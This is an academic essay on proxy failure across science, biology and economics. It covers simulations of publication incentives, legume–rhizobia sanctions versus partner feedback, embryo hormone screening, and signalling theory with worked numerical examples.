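Universities have a goal when they hire scientists, and many judge candidates partly by how much they have published. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) asked what happens if no scientist changes their methods in response. In their simulation, 100 laboratories each follow a fixed method. Laboratories that publish more are more likely to train the founders of new laboratories, which copy their method with small random changes.

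Each laboratory puts some level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, into avoiding errors. Careful work is slow, so in each time step the laboratory starts a study with probability

1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*

One in ten new hypotheses is true. A laboratory has a power *W*, the probability that it detects a true hypothesis, which starts at 0.8. The probability that it mistakenly confirms a false one is

*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

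In the simulation, journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. After each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten more and lets the one with the highest lifetime pay-off found a successor. Each run lasted a million steps, and Smaldino and McElreath averaged the results of 50 runs.

The formulas imply the following averages for a laboratory that tests only new hypotheses:

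| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | True findings per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 5 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 6 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 8 | 88% |

A laboratory with an effort of 1 publishes almost nine times as much as one with an effort of 75. When effort could evolve and power was fixed, effort fell and false findings came to dominate the literature. Laboratories ended up confirming every hypothesis they tested when power could evolve instead and effort was fixed.

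In the fourth column, the number of true findings rises as effort falls, because careless laboratories run more studies and their power stays the same in the model. This is still proxy failure, because readers can't tell the 8 true papers from the 60 false ones. It would not be proxy failure if the goal were only to publish as many true findings as possible.

Smaldino and McElreath then made every replication publishable and worth half as much as a new result, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the paper had earned. Effort still collapsed, even when they forced half of all studies to be replications.

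Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed this conclusion, but found that the original program had mistakenly ignored each laboratory's evolving tendency to replicate. With the error fixed, replications grew to nearly 100% of all studies and then declined. A careful laboratory gets a positive result from only one new hypothesis in eight, so a guaranteed half-credit for a replication is worth more on average. But a sloppy replication earns the same credit as a careful one and takes less time, so effort also fell while replications were common. Once effort was low enough for most new hypotheses to come out positive, new studies again earned more credit on average than replications.

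The model assumes that negative results are hard to publish and that careful work is slow. Smaldino and McElreath think either assumption would be enough for the conclusion, though they did not test how it depends on every parameter. Their evidence from real science is indirect. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period. Selection for quantity would explain why such a well-known fault persisted. But the model predicts that methods get worse until they reach a floor, and these figures show no trend, so either the decline had finished by 1960 or something else kept power low.

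### Inherited methods and chosen effort

No one in that simulation cares about the truth or decides how hard to work. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, a preprint, added both, and developed the model further in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022). The model draws the proxy and the goal as two arrows with an angle *γ* between them, like the teachers' *g* and *f*. A researcher's methods point in a direction *θ*, measured from the proxy, and her effort *e* determines how far she goes in that direction:

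proxy = *e* cos *θ*

goal = *e* cos(*γ* − *θ*)

Agents in the multitask model choose both the amount of effort and its direction, whereas Braganza's agents choose only the amount and inherit the direction from whoever trained them. They gain something from serving the goal, and they also want to stay above a survival threshold that depends on how everyone else is doing. If competition is set at 0.9, only the top 10% on the proxy are safe, and the rest risk losing their place to a newcomer trained by one of the winners.

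Suppose *γ* is 45 degrees, the threshold is 9 and effort costs *e*²/10. A researcher whose methods aim purely at the proxy reaches the threshold with an effort of 9, at a cost of 8.1. One whose methods aim purely at the goal needs an effort of 12.7, at a cost of 16.2. Braganza found that when competition was mild, goal-oriented agents worked especially hard to keep up and contributed the most. When it was intense, they were the most likely to give up, even if they were talented. Moderate competition therefore served the goal best in these runs.

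In the long run, agents who cared about the goal stopped the population from becoming fully proxy-oriented. This is surprising, because selection in the model depends only on the proxy. A simplified version shows how it can happen. Replace the threshold with a steady reward of 1 per unit of proxy, let each unit of the goal also be worth 1 to the researcher, and let effort cost half its square. She then chooses an effort of cos *θ* + cos(45° − *θ*), which gives:

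| Direction of methods, *θ* | Effort | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (pure proxy) | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.21 |
| 11.25° | 1.81 | 1.78 | 1.51 |
| 22.5° | 1.85 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 45° (pure goal) | 1.71 | 1.21 | 1.71 |

Researchers at 11.25 degrees score highest on the proxy, so selection on the proxy favours them. They work harder than those who pursue only the proxy because they find their work more worthwhile, and the extra effort more than makes up for working at an angle to the proxy. Researchers free to choose their methods would choose 22.5 degrees, the direction that suits them best, while selection would move them to 0 if they cared nothing for the goal. Choice and selection together produce a direction that neither would produce alone, as Braganza also reports from the full simulation.

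We don't know how closely real scientists resemble these agents. Braganza points out that the simulation reproduces patterns from laboratory contests, such as a split between people who try hard and people who give up. That supports the part of the model about effort, but a contest that lasts an afternoon provides little evidence about methods that pass from supervisor to student.

Braganza also questions economists' usual assumption that the market removes badly designed rewards. A firm with a foolish bonus scheme may lose out to a rival, but science as a whole has no obvious rival. Another commentary on John and colleagues' article argues that academia has gone further than they describe, with different players reinforcing each other's proxy failures, outsiders exploiting them, and some proxies displacing the goal itself. For example, a university that counts articles and a publisher that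 charges for each one both benefit when researchers write more. Contract theory has difficulty with this because its principal, by definition, wants the goal and merely cannot observe it.

### Telling choice from selection

Smaldino and McElreath set out two explanations for poor research methods. Scientists may see that weak studies help their careers and run them for that reason. Or they may be doing their best with methods that spread because they produce publications. Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mixture and consider the evidence insufficient to decide. Both explanations predict too many careless papers, but they differ on other points:

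| | Researchers respond to incentives | Hiring selects among methods |
|---|---|---|
| When methods change | Soon after the rules do | As laboratories close and open |
| What researchers believe | They often know the method is weak | They may think it is sound |
| Effect of stronger rewards | Worse methods | Mainly a faster decline |
| After the reward ends | Methods recover if researchers care about quality | Weak methods persist until something selects against them |

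The best evidence would come from following the same laboratories over time. Suppose the average study in a field shrinks from 100 participants to 80. Every laboratory may have cut its studies to 80, or half may always have used 120 and half 80, and those using 120 closed and were replaced by copies of the others. The average falls equally in both cases, but in the second no laboratory changed its study size. Even a change within laboratories would not settle the matter if they had copied a successful neighbour without asking why it was successful.

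By this standard, the evidence from schools and training centres clearly favours incentives. Cheating in Chicago varied with the rewards a classroom faced, and training centres changed when they closed cases as the fiscal year ended, much too fast for one kind of centre to have replaced another. Science has no equally clear case. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes a model by Higginson and Munafò in which researchers advance their careers most by running small studies with 10 to 40% power. The observed average of 24% falls within that range, but selection could also produce that range.

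The difference matters for reform. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) simulated changes such as better peer review and less bias against negative results. Under many conditions, published false findings fell much more than laboratories' own error rates, because journals filtered out more mistakes while hiring committees still favoured whoever published more. The published literature could therefore improve while laboratories' methods stayed as bad as before.

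Tiokhin and colleagues draw on Muir's hens to propose that universities and funders evaluate groups of scientists instead of individuals. Group evaluation would credit people who mentor students, check code or review papers carefully, and count the harm done by a productive colleague who exploits students. In the multitask model, this replaces a distorted measure with a better one instead of just weakening the reward.

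But scientists can decide to leave the work to others. If nine people share the credit for an extra paper equally, each receives a ninth of the reward for writing it. Muir's hens could not reason this way, and because cage-mates had the same father, a family that did well together also passed on its genes together. In the Indian experiment with teachers, group bonuses raised scores about half as much as individual bonuses after two years. Group evaluation could therefore reduce both sabotage and effort, and the hens provide evidence only about sabotage.

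## Legumes and root bacteria: contract theory tested in biology

A pea plant feeds or starves whole nodules, much as Muir kept or rejected whole cages of hens. Nodules are small swellings on the plant's roots that house bacteria called rhizobia. Rhizobia fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia the plant can use. In return, the plant gives them carbon compounds from photosynthesis. The bacteria multiply inside the nodule, and when it breaks down, those that can still reproduce return to the soil.

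Fixing nitrogen consumes carbon that the bacteria could use to reproduce, so a strain that fixes little may leave more descendants. Biologists call such strains cheats. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* notes that rhizobia can divide in hours, while their host takes months or years to produce a new generation. Cheating can therefore evolve much faster than a plant's defences against it.

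In contract theory terms, the plant is the principal and a strain of rhizobia is the agent. The hidden action is the share of carbon that the bacteria use to fix nitrogen, the performance measure is the nitrogen that reaches the plant from a nodule, and the reward is more carbon. The agent's option to refuse the contract corresponds to the rhizobia's ability to live in the soil without a host.

Other parts of the theory fit less well. No court enforces the exchange, and Hammerstein and Noë (2016) note in *Biological trade and markets* that trade between organisms needs terms that stabilize themselves. The bacteria do not choose their effort; as with the hens, the mix of strains changes because some leave more descendants. In peas, the bacteria that fix nitrogen cannot reproduce, so any benefit goes to other bacteria in the nodule, as if an employer paid a worker's relatives. Finally, a principal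 anticipates the agent's response when setting the reward, and biologists disagree about whether plants have evolved to do anything equivalent.

### Nodules without nitrogen

Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, in *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2003), made normally cooperative rhizobia on soybeans behave like cheats by replacing the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole plants, half of a plant's root system and individual nodules. The smaller-scale tests matter because a whole plant deprived of nitrogen might grow badly and feed all its bacteria less, whereas a difference between two parts of one root system means that the plant discriminates among its bacteria.

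The rhizobia's reproductive success fell by about half. Kiers and colleagues suspected the plants had reduced the nodules' oxygen supply, and interpreted the result as a sanction that could keep rhizobia cooperative.

### Punishment or thrift

Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010), in *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*, used the theory of employment contracts to distinguish between two explanations for such results. The first, host sanctions, is that hosts have evolved to punish cheats, even though doing so does the hosts some harm. The second, partner fidelity feedback, is that a host invests where the return is good, so a partner that provides little receives little as a side effect. The Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010) compares a cheat under the second explanation to infertile soil and a good partner to a patch of sunlight.

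A small model shows how feedback could be enough. It is simpler than Weyl and colleagues' own, and its formulas are invented. Suppose each nodule holds one strain, which spends a fraction *e* of its carbon on fixing nitrogen and the rest on reproducing. If the plant supplies an amount of carbon *w*, its net gain is

2*ne*√*w* − *w*

where *n* is the value of nitrogen to the plant. The square root means that each extra unit of carbon brings in less nitrogen than the last. The plant gains most by supplying *w* = *n*²*e*², which leaves the bacteria (1 − *e*)*w* for reproduction. With *n* = 1:

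| Fraction spent on fixing, *e* | Carbon supplied, *w* | Left for reproduction | Left if every nodule got 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

If every nodule received the same amount of carbon, selection would favour strains that fixed no nitrogen, but when the plant merely avoids waste, selection favours strains that use two-thirds of their carbon to fix nitrogen.

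A true principal could do better by refusing all carbon to any nodule with *e* below 0.99. Only strains that met the standard would then reproduce, and the plant's net gain from each nodule would rise from 0.44 to 0.98. But the plant would have to carry out the threat, even though cutting off a strain with *e* = 0.3 forgoes a gain of 0.09 and the benefit comes only later, as better strains spread through soil that other plants share. Economists call this a commitment problem. It is one reason to think punishment that also harms the host is unlikely to evolve from scratch, which is what Weyl and colleagues found in their model of how hosts and partners evolve together.

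### Changing the measure without changing the work

In both explanations, the host's response is a schedule linking measured service to reward, so contract theory could make falsifiable predictions here. An experimenter can stop nitrogen from reaching the host without making the bacteria less cooperative, or make the nitrogen less valuable by fertilizing the soil. Nobody could similarly stop a teacher's work from affecting test scores while the teaching carried on as usual.

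The explanations differ most clearly if punishment responds to cheating itself:

| What happens | Feedback predicts | Punishment of cheating predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative rhizobia have no nitrogen to fix | Less support | No change | Less support |
| Rhizobia fix nitrogen, but the soil has plenty | Less support | No change | Less support |
| Yucca flower damaged, no moth eggs | Flower dropped | Flower kept | Flower dropped |

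The last row concerns yuccas and yucca moths, whose partnership biologists have known about since 1872, according to *Yuccas, Yucca Moths, and Coevolution* (Pellmyr, 2003). The moths pollinate yucca flowers and lay eggs in them, and the larvae eat some of the seeds. A yucca drops flowers that contain too many eggs or too little pollen, which looks like punishment because the larvae in a dropped flower die. But *What keeps mutualists honest—cake, or death?* (2010), a post on the blog Denim and Tweed, explains that egg-laying damages the tissue that becomes seeds, and that such damage makes a yucca drop flowers even when there are no eggs. The post was written by a yucca researcher who had tended to think of the response as punishment. Similarly, acacias that house ants shed branches that insects have stripped of leaves. This hurts ants that failed to defend the branches, but acacias without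 ants shed such branches too.

Weyl and colleagues concluded that the published data on legumes and yuccas fit feedback rather than sanctions. The data do count against the idea that hosts punish only cheating, but a host that had evolved to punish might be unable to detect cheating directly. A yucca that cannot sense eggs could use damage as a proxy for them and would then also drop flowers that an experimenter had damaged. Likewise, a soybean might punish any nodule that delivers no nitrogen because it has no other sign of cheating. The fertilizer test avoids this problem but has another, because a plant could save carbon when nitrogen is plentiful and still punish cheats when it is scarce.

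Kiers and other biologists objected in a letter that many bacteria or moths share one host, and that sanctions may be no more than an efficient way to distribute resources, with harm to cheats as a side effect. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues answered in *Reply to Kiers et al* (2011) that a plant can respond to each root, shoot or flower separately, so the model works with many partners. They agreed about efficient distribution but said this was what they called feedback, so much of the dispute is about words. It remains unclear whether hosts cut support further than their own immediate interest requires. To find out, researchers would have to compare a plant's actual response with the one that would benefit it most, not just show that cheats suffer.

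Fertilizer experiments have given mixed results. When researchers fertilized *Lotus japonicus*, it formed miniature nodules and stopped discriminating between strains that fixed nitrogen and strains that did not. Soybeans given nitrate discriminated as strongly as before. In the model above, halving *n* cuts every nodule's carbon to a quarter and leaves the ratios between nodules unchanged. This resembles the soybean result, but it explains only the smaller nodules in *Lotus*, not the loss of discrimination. In *Medicago truncatula*, a relative of alfalfa, non-fixing mutants, nitrogen-free air and plentiful nitrogen all triggered similar changes in the nodules, as feedback predicts. But the plants also activated genes associated with defence against disease, which suggests a more active response than withdrawing support.

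### A mediocre strain with and without competition

In more recent experiments, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026, *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*) gave each pea plant two of three strains of rhizobia. The strains were genetically identical except for changes that affected nitrogen fixation. One fixed nitrogen at the full rate, one at about 30% of that rate and one not at all.

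Nodules with the 30% strain held fewer nitrogen-fixing bacteria when the plant also had the full-rate strain than when it also had the non-fixing one. Their reproductive bacteria were smaller, a sign of starvation, but no fewer after 28 days. In an earlier experiment by Westhoek and colleagues in 2021, their numbers had dropped sharply by day 56. That experiment was the first to show that peas sanction the intermediate strain only when a better one is available.

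Feedback explains this easily. Suppose the plant has a fixed amount of carbon to divide between two nodules and wants as much nitrogen as possible. In the model above, each nodule's share is then proportional to *e*². Setting *e* to 1, 0.3 and 0 for the three strains gives:

| Nodule | Share beside the full-rate strain | Share beside the 30% strain | Share beside the non-fixing strain |
|---|---|---|---|
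| Full-rate strain | – | 92% | 100% |
| 30% strain | 8% | – | 100% |
| Non-fixing strain | 0% | 0% | – |

Only the 30% strain's share depends much on its competitor. Underwood and colleagues found the same pattern for the number of nitrogen-fixing bacteria in a nodule. The size of the reproductive bacteria in non-fixing nodules does not fit this pattern, because they were smaller when the competitor was the full-rate strain than when it was the 30% strain.

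These results are evidence against a fixed minimum, because a plant that enforced one would have cut off the 30% strain in both cases. They do not rule out a plant that punishes whichever nodule does worse than the rest, much as New Jersey ranked its job-training centres against one another.

### Screening before entry

Sanctions and feedback both act after bacteria have entered the roots. Before that, the host faces a hidden-type problem because it cannot tell good partners from bad ones. *Let the Right One In* (Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues, 2011) adapted the economic theory of screening, in which the uninformed party sets conditions that only suitable partners find worth accepting.

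In their numerical example, half of the potential partners are good. A host gets a payoff of 1 with a good partner, 0.4 with a bad one and 0.8 alone. Partners of both types get 1 from an undemanding host and 0.8 from living alone, so both move in, and the host averages 0.7, less than the 0.8 it would get alone. Now suppose the host sets up a barrier that takes 0.1 from good partners that enter, 0.8 from bad ones and 0.05 from the host itself. Good partners still enter, because they get 0.9, but bad ones would get only 0.2 and stay away. The host now has a good partner half of the time and is alone the other half, so it averages 0.9, or 0.85 after subtracting the 0.05. Unlike punishment, the barrier benefits the host that builds it, because it keeps bad partners out right away.

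A host may also want both good and bad partners, on different terms. Suppose good partners value a unit of reward at 2 and bad ones at 1, and a reward of *w* costs the host *w*²/2. If the host could tell them apart, it would offer good partners a reward of 2 for an effort of 4 and bad ones a reward of 1 for an effort of 1, leaving neither type with a net gain. If it cannot tell them apart, good partners will take the easier offer, which gives them a net gain of 1. The host can match that gain by lowering the effort in the demanding offer from 4 to 3, and any slight further improvement will attract good partners. Bad partners would lose about 1 by accepting it. The host then gains about 1 from each good partner instead of 2, but that is still better than the 0.5 it would gain if they took the easier offer.

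Archetti and colleagues' main biological case is the bobtail squid, which houses glowing bacteria in a light organ. Their light may hide the squid's shadow from predators. Producing light takes about 20% of a bacterium's metabolic capacity, and mutants that do not glow grow faster in the laboratory. Yet researchers have found only glowing strains in the squid. The light organ is rich in enzymes that turn oxygen into toxic compounds, and the reaction that produces light uses up the oxygen first. Mutants with impaired light production are three to four times worse at colonizing the squid. Survival in the light organ is therefore a proxy that is hard to game, because the reaction that protects the bacterium also makes the light.

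### Carbon without the service

Legumes have no such protection when bacteria enter the root. Rhizobia get in by exchanging chemical signals with the root, and a strain can send the right signals without fixing any nitrogen. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017) gave peas strains that differed only in a gene essential for fixation, and the plants could not keep the non-fixing strain out. Non-fixing soil bacteria can also gain the ability to send these signals by taking up DNA from compatible rhizobia.

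This is proxy failure in the strict sense. The signal stands for a useful partner, and bacteria that send it receive a place to live and some carbon whether or not they fix nitrogen. In the multitask model, signalling and fixing would be two tasks, and entry would reward only the first. The failure is open if the signals never indicated how much nitrogen a strain would fix, and closed if rewarding them has spread strains that signal without fixing. The pea experiment can't be used to determine which, because the researchers built its strains to send the same signals.

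A second failure occurs when two strains share a nodule, because the nodule's output is a poor measure of each strain's contribution. In the model above, suppose a strain with *e* = 0.67 shares a nodule equally with one that fixes nothing. The average *e* falls to 0.33, and the nodule's carbon falls from 0.44 to 0.11. The non-fixing strain keeps its whole share of 0.056 for reproduction, three times the fixing strain's 0.019, although it would have received no carbon if it were alone in a nodule.

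*Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating* reports such an advantage in *Rhizobium etli*. On plants given both mutant and normal strains, about 40% of nodules were mixed, and the mutants outcompeted the normal strain inside them. Underwood and colleagues found that peas sanctioned each mixed nodule as a whole, treating both strains alike. They conclude that sharing a nodule is not a particularly effective way to cheat, although it also exposes the cooperative strain to the sanction. *Managing Friends and Foes*, another pea experiment, found that non-fixing bacteria occupied less space than fixing ones in mixed nodules, except on plants attacked by aphids. Peas may therefore discriminate within nodules under some conditions.

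Weyl and colleagues' model explains why cheating may not benefit the cheat, but it does not describe how a measure gets worse. Steidinger (2015) models mixed nodules, where cheats tend to outcompete cooperators inside each nodule while the host's response favours nodules with more cooperators. *Sanctions, Partner Recognition, and Variation in Mutualism* comes closest to a formal model of proxy failure. In its model, separate genes control a partner's signals and its cooperation, and separate host genes control recognition and sanctions. Cooperative and uncooperative partners can then coexist without destabilizing the partnership. Foster and Kokko, in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, add that hosts may need some cheats, because without them selection would no longer favour the ability to discriminate.

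None of these three models came from contract theory, and their main question is whether cooperation survives, rather than how well a signal predicts service as hosts rely on it more. Researchers could study the second question by adapting Courty and Marschke's test for job-training measures. They would compare how well signals predict nitrogen fixation among rhizobia from soils with and without a long history of legumes. If the soils were otherwise similar, a weaker relationship where legumes had long rewarded the signals would suggest closed failure.

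## Embryo hormones and peacock tails: hidden quality instead of hidden effort

Legumes admit bacteria on the basis of a chemical signal, before the bacteria have fixed any nitrogen. Pregnant mammals similarly use a hormone to screen their embryos. In *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (2020), McCoy and Haig compare this screening to a high-stakes exam and argue that embryos have evolved to score well on it without becoming any healthier. They make the same argument about the displays animals use to attract mates.

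### Embryos that pass a hormone test

The earlier a mother's body rejects an unhealthy embryo, the fewer resources it puts into that embryo. At least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception.

An embryo survives only if its mother has enough progesterone. For about the first seven weeks, this hormone comes mainly from the corpus luteum, which forms in the ovary from the follicle that released the egg. In most mammals the mother's pituitary gland keeps the corpus luteum working by releasing luteinizing hormone (LH). In humans the amount of LH the corpus luteum needs rises steeply after ovulation. If the supply falls short, progesterone drops and the mother menstruates about two weeks after ovulating, losing any embryo.

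Human embryos make up the shortfall themselves. Monkeys and apes, and separately horses, evolved a version of LH that their embryos produce, called chorionic gonadotropin (CG). CG, the hormone that home pregnancy tests detect, enters the mother's blood and keeps the corpus luteum producing progesterone.

Embryos benefit from passing the test even when their mothers would do better to reject them. Suppose ending a pregnancy lets the mother have another child with an 80% chance of surviving. She will leave more descendants by ending it if the present embryo's chance is below 80%. But a rare gene in the embryo has only a 50% chance of being in a full sibling, so a gene that keeps the embryo alive will spread if the embryo's own chance is above 40%. Between 40% and 80%, selection on embryos opposes selection on mothers, which biologists call parent–offspring conflict.

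McCoy and Haig suggest that CG began as a way for embryos to get around whatever test mothers used before. Mothers then evolved to require more of the hormone, which made it a new test, because an embryo that makes a lot of CG must at least be able to build and process proteins. Embryos in turn evolved ways to raise their CG levels without being healthier. Each set of human chromosomes has six copies of the gene for one part of the hormone, compared with three in rhesus macaques. Human CG also lasts longer in the blood than LH, with a half-life of 11 to 462 hours compared with 21 to 25 minutes. At a steady rate of production, a hormone's level is proportional to its half-life, so even a half-life of 11 hours would raise the level almost thirtyfold.

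Researchers have measured the gene copies and half-lives, but the order of events is an inference, and McCoy and Haig present the first step as a conjecture. The steep rise in the need for LH does not occur in mammals whose embryos make no CG, which supports their account. It is harder to tell whether this is proxy failure. The amount of hormone has clearly escalated, but we don't know whether it has become a worse guide to embryo health, because nobody can measure how well it tracked health in ancestral primates.

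### Red feathers and wrapped gifts

Many female birds and fish prefer males with bright red, orange or yellow colouring. These colours often come from carotenoid pigments, and biologists commonly regard them as honest signals of health, either because they take many resources to produce or because they depend on a well-functioning metabolism. But females cannot always tell what produces the colour. John and colleagues describe male fish that make other pigments of a similar colour, which may take fewer resources, and male birds whose feathers contain structures that intensify the colour without more pigment. McCoy, Shultz and colleagues examined carotenoid-coloured birds with an electron microscope and report such deceptive structures in *The Corruption of Honest Signals*.

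Male long-tailed dance flies bring females food in exchange for mating, and they prefer females with swollen abdomens, which suggest well-developed eggs. Just before mating, the females swallow air to inflate pouches in their abdomens, which hides how developed their eggs are. In a related species without pouches, abdomen size indicates egg development. If the ancestors of the long-tailed species resembled this relative, abdomen size stopped indicating egg development because males chose mates by it. This would be closed proxy failure, although a comparison of two species is weak evidence.

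Male nursery web spiders also bring gifts of food, often wrapped in silk. In one set of field trials, 58% of males offered worthless gifts. They wrapped these in more silk, which hid the contents and kept the female busy for longer. These males were not in poor condition, so a female could not treat a worthless gift as a sign of a weak male.

### Why the multitask model does not fit

In the multitask model, the principal rewards a measure to get the agent to do something. A bird that chooses a red mate, by contrast, wants a male that is already healthy. Mating with him does not make him healthier, but choosing healthy mates can improve the next generation if health is heritable, as the breeder's equation describes.

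The female has to choose a mate, and redness may be the best evidence she has of a male's quality. If we applied the model anyway, it would wrongly imply that she should ignore redness. The effects of the male's actions on the goal, *f*, would all be zero because nothing he does changes his quality, so the best bonus, *f*·*g*/|*g*|², would be zero too.

David Haig draws a similar distinction in a commentary on John and colleagues' article. An employer uses a bonus to motivate good work before the evaluation, and a job interview to predict good work afterward. The danger in an interview is that a weak candidate will imitate a strong one.

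Mate choice and embryo screening are therefore hidden-type problems. The relevant mathematics is signalling theory, which economists developed alongside contract theory. It covers what a receiver can infer from a signal when the sender benefits from appearing better than it is.

### What keeps a signal honest

A signal can separate good senders from bad ones if it is harder for bad senders to produce. The economist Michael Spence gave this standard answer in 1973, and the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea for animals in 1975.

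Suppose that mating is worth 1 to any male. A unit of redness costs a healthy male 0.5 and a sickly male 1, and females accept any male whose redness reaches a certain threshold. A male produces just enough redness to reach it if doing so costs less than 1:

| Threshold | Cost to a healthy male | Cost to a sickly male | Who reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Both |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Healthy males only |
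| 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | Neither |

Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two kinds of male. If *c*(*x*, *q*) is the cost of a signal *x* to a sender of quality *q*, the general condition is

∂²*c* / ∂*x*∂*q* < 0

which means that each extra unit of signal costs less for a sender of higher quality. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain that if receivers also give better treatment to senders of higher quality, there is an equilibrium in which the signal reveals quality exactly. The signal is then a perfect proxy, however much the senders spend on it.

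If a new pigment lets sickly males produce redness at a cost of 0.5 per unit, the same as healthy males, no threshold can separate the two groups and the proxy fails. If the pigment instead halves the original cost for both groups, thresholds between 2 and 4 will separate them. Females then have to demand twice as much redness, but they learn as much from it as before.

According to Zahavi's handicap principle, wasteful signals are reliable because fitter animals can bear more waste. Alan Grafen published a mathematical model supporting the principle in 1990. John and colleagues report that many biologists accept it, but others, including Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó in 2020, reject it as an error. John and colleagues add that the conclusions often depend on which parts of the system people tacitly assume are at equilibrium.

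The example shows that a signal can be honest without being wasteful. Even if redness did healthy males no harm, a threshold of 1.5 would still exclude sickly males because of the harm they would suffer by exaggerating. Finding that peacocks' tails are a burden therefore does not show that they are honest signals. The better test is whether producing a larger display harms males in poor condition more than others.

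### Unequal ability to exaggerate

The condition on costs assumes that senders differ only in quality. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies senders who also differ in gaming ability, meaning how easily they can raise the signal. A very red bird may then be very healthy or just good at producing redness.

Suppose each extra unit of signal is worth *s* to the sender, where *s* stands for the stakes. Without stakes, a sender of quality *q* would produce a signal equal to *q*. Exaggerating by an amount *d* costs *d*²/2*k*, where *k* is its gaming ability, so it gains most from an exaggeration of *d* = *sk*. The signal is therefore

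*x* = *q* + *sk*

For now, assume that the stakes are fixed, so receivers do not change how they respond. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, the variance of the signal is 1 + *s*², of which only 1 comes from quality:

| Stakes *s* | Share of variance due to quality | Share due to gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
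| 2 | 20% | 80% |

This is closed proxy failure, derived from senders' options and their costs. The signal is perfect until the stakes rise, and at high stakes it mainly measures gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing a signal to more observers can make it less informative for those who already see it. For example, if a second audience raises the stakes from 1 to 2, the share due to quality falls from 50% to 20% for the first audience as well.

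How closely the signal tracks quality depends on whether healthy senders are better or worse at gaming. At stakes of 1, quality accounts for 75% of the signal's variance if the correlation between quality and gaming ability is 0.5, and 25% if it is −0.5. With a perfect positive correlation, the signal reveals quality exactly, as in Spence's theory. McCoy and Haig point out that low-quality males have more to gain from exaggerating, which would lower the correlation. The spiders that gave worthless gifts were in no worse condition than others, which suggests a correlation near zero in that species.

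The signal also remains informative if all senders are equally good at gaming. If *k* is 1 for everyone, stakes of 2 raise every signal by 2 and leave the ranking unchanged. For the same reason, the measure in the job-training example stayed correlated with the goal when every centre could manipulate its dates equally well.

This may describe the embryo hormone. Let *x* be the logarithm of an embryo's CG level, so that multiplying the level by a constant adds a constant to *x*. Suppose a mutation adds 2 to *x*, whatever the embryo's quality, and gradually spreads through the population:

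| Embryos with the mutation | Average rise in signal | Share of variance due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 74% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 74% |
| 100% | 2 | 100% |

The signal is least informative halfway through the mutation's spread, when a high level may mean either that an embryo is healthy or that it has the mutation. Once every embryo has the mutation, mothers can raise the required level by 2 and screen as well as before. Extra gene copies and a longer half-life could therefore have caused temporary proxy failure and lasting inflation. The numbers are invented, but the pattern explains how a signal can grow enormously and still be informative.

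### Receivers who respond

The stakes are not really fixed, because they depend on how strongly receivers respond to the signal. Frankel and Kartik's other paper lets the receiver choose a weight, *β*, to put on it. Her aim is to match her response to the sender's quality, and her loss is the square of the difference. If the stakes equal *β*, and quality and gaming ability are unrelated with variances of 1 as before, her average loss is

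(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

once she has corrected for the average exaggeration. The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from responding to differences in gaming ability.

A receiver who has only seen signals without stakes would set *β* to 1. Senders would then exaggerate, and a new estimate would tell her to use 0.5. At that weight they would exaggerate less, and the next estimate would be 0.8. Further estimates would settle at about 0.68, where the best response to the data is the one that produced the data. But she would do better with 0.59:

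| Receiver's policy | Weight *β* | Share of variance due to quality | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Keep adjusting to the data | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Expect no gaming | 1 | 50% | 1 |

A receiver who expects no gaming does no better than one who ignores the signal. The receiver does best by deliberately underusing the signal, which keeps it more accurate. This resembles the advice in contract theory to weaken rewards for distorted measures, but here a weaker reward helps by preserving information rather than by saving effort.

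A receiver following this policy would be tempted to abandon it. At a weight of 0.59, her data would show that 0.74 was better, and she could gain by switching as long as the senders did not notice. Frankel and Kartik note that in a competitive market, a bank that makes less use of credit scores than the data justify is at a disadvantage. The same should apply to peahens. A peahen that gave too little weight to tails would choose worse mates than her rivals, and males would not evolve smaller tails because of her alone. Natural selection should therefore lead to a weight of something like 0.68, while a principal who can commit to a weight gets 0.59. The legume that would have gained from refusing carbon to mediocre bacteria had the same commitment problem.

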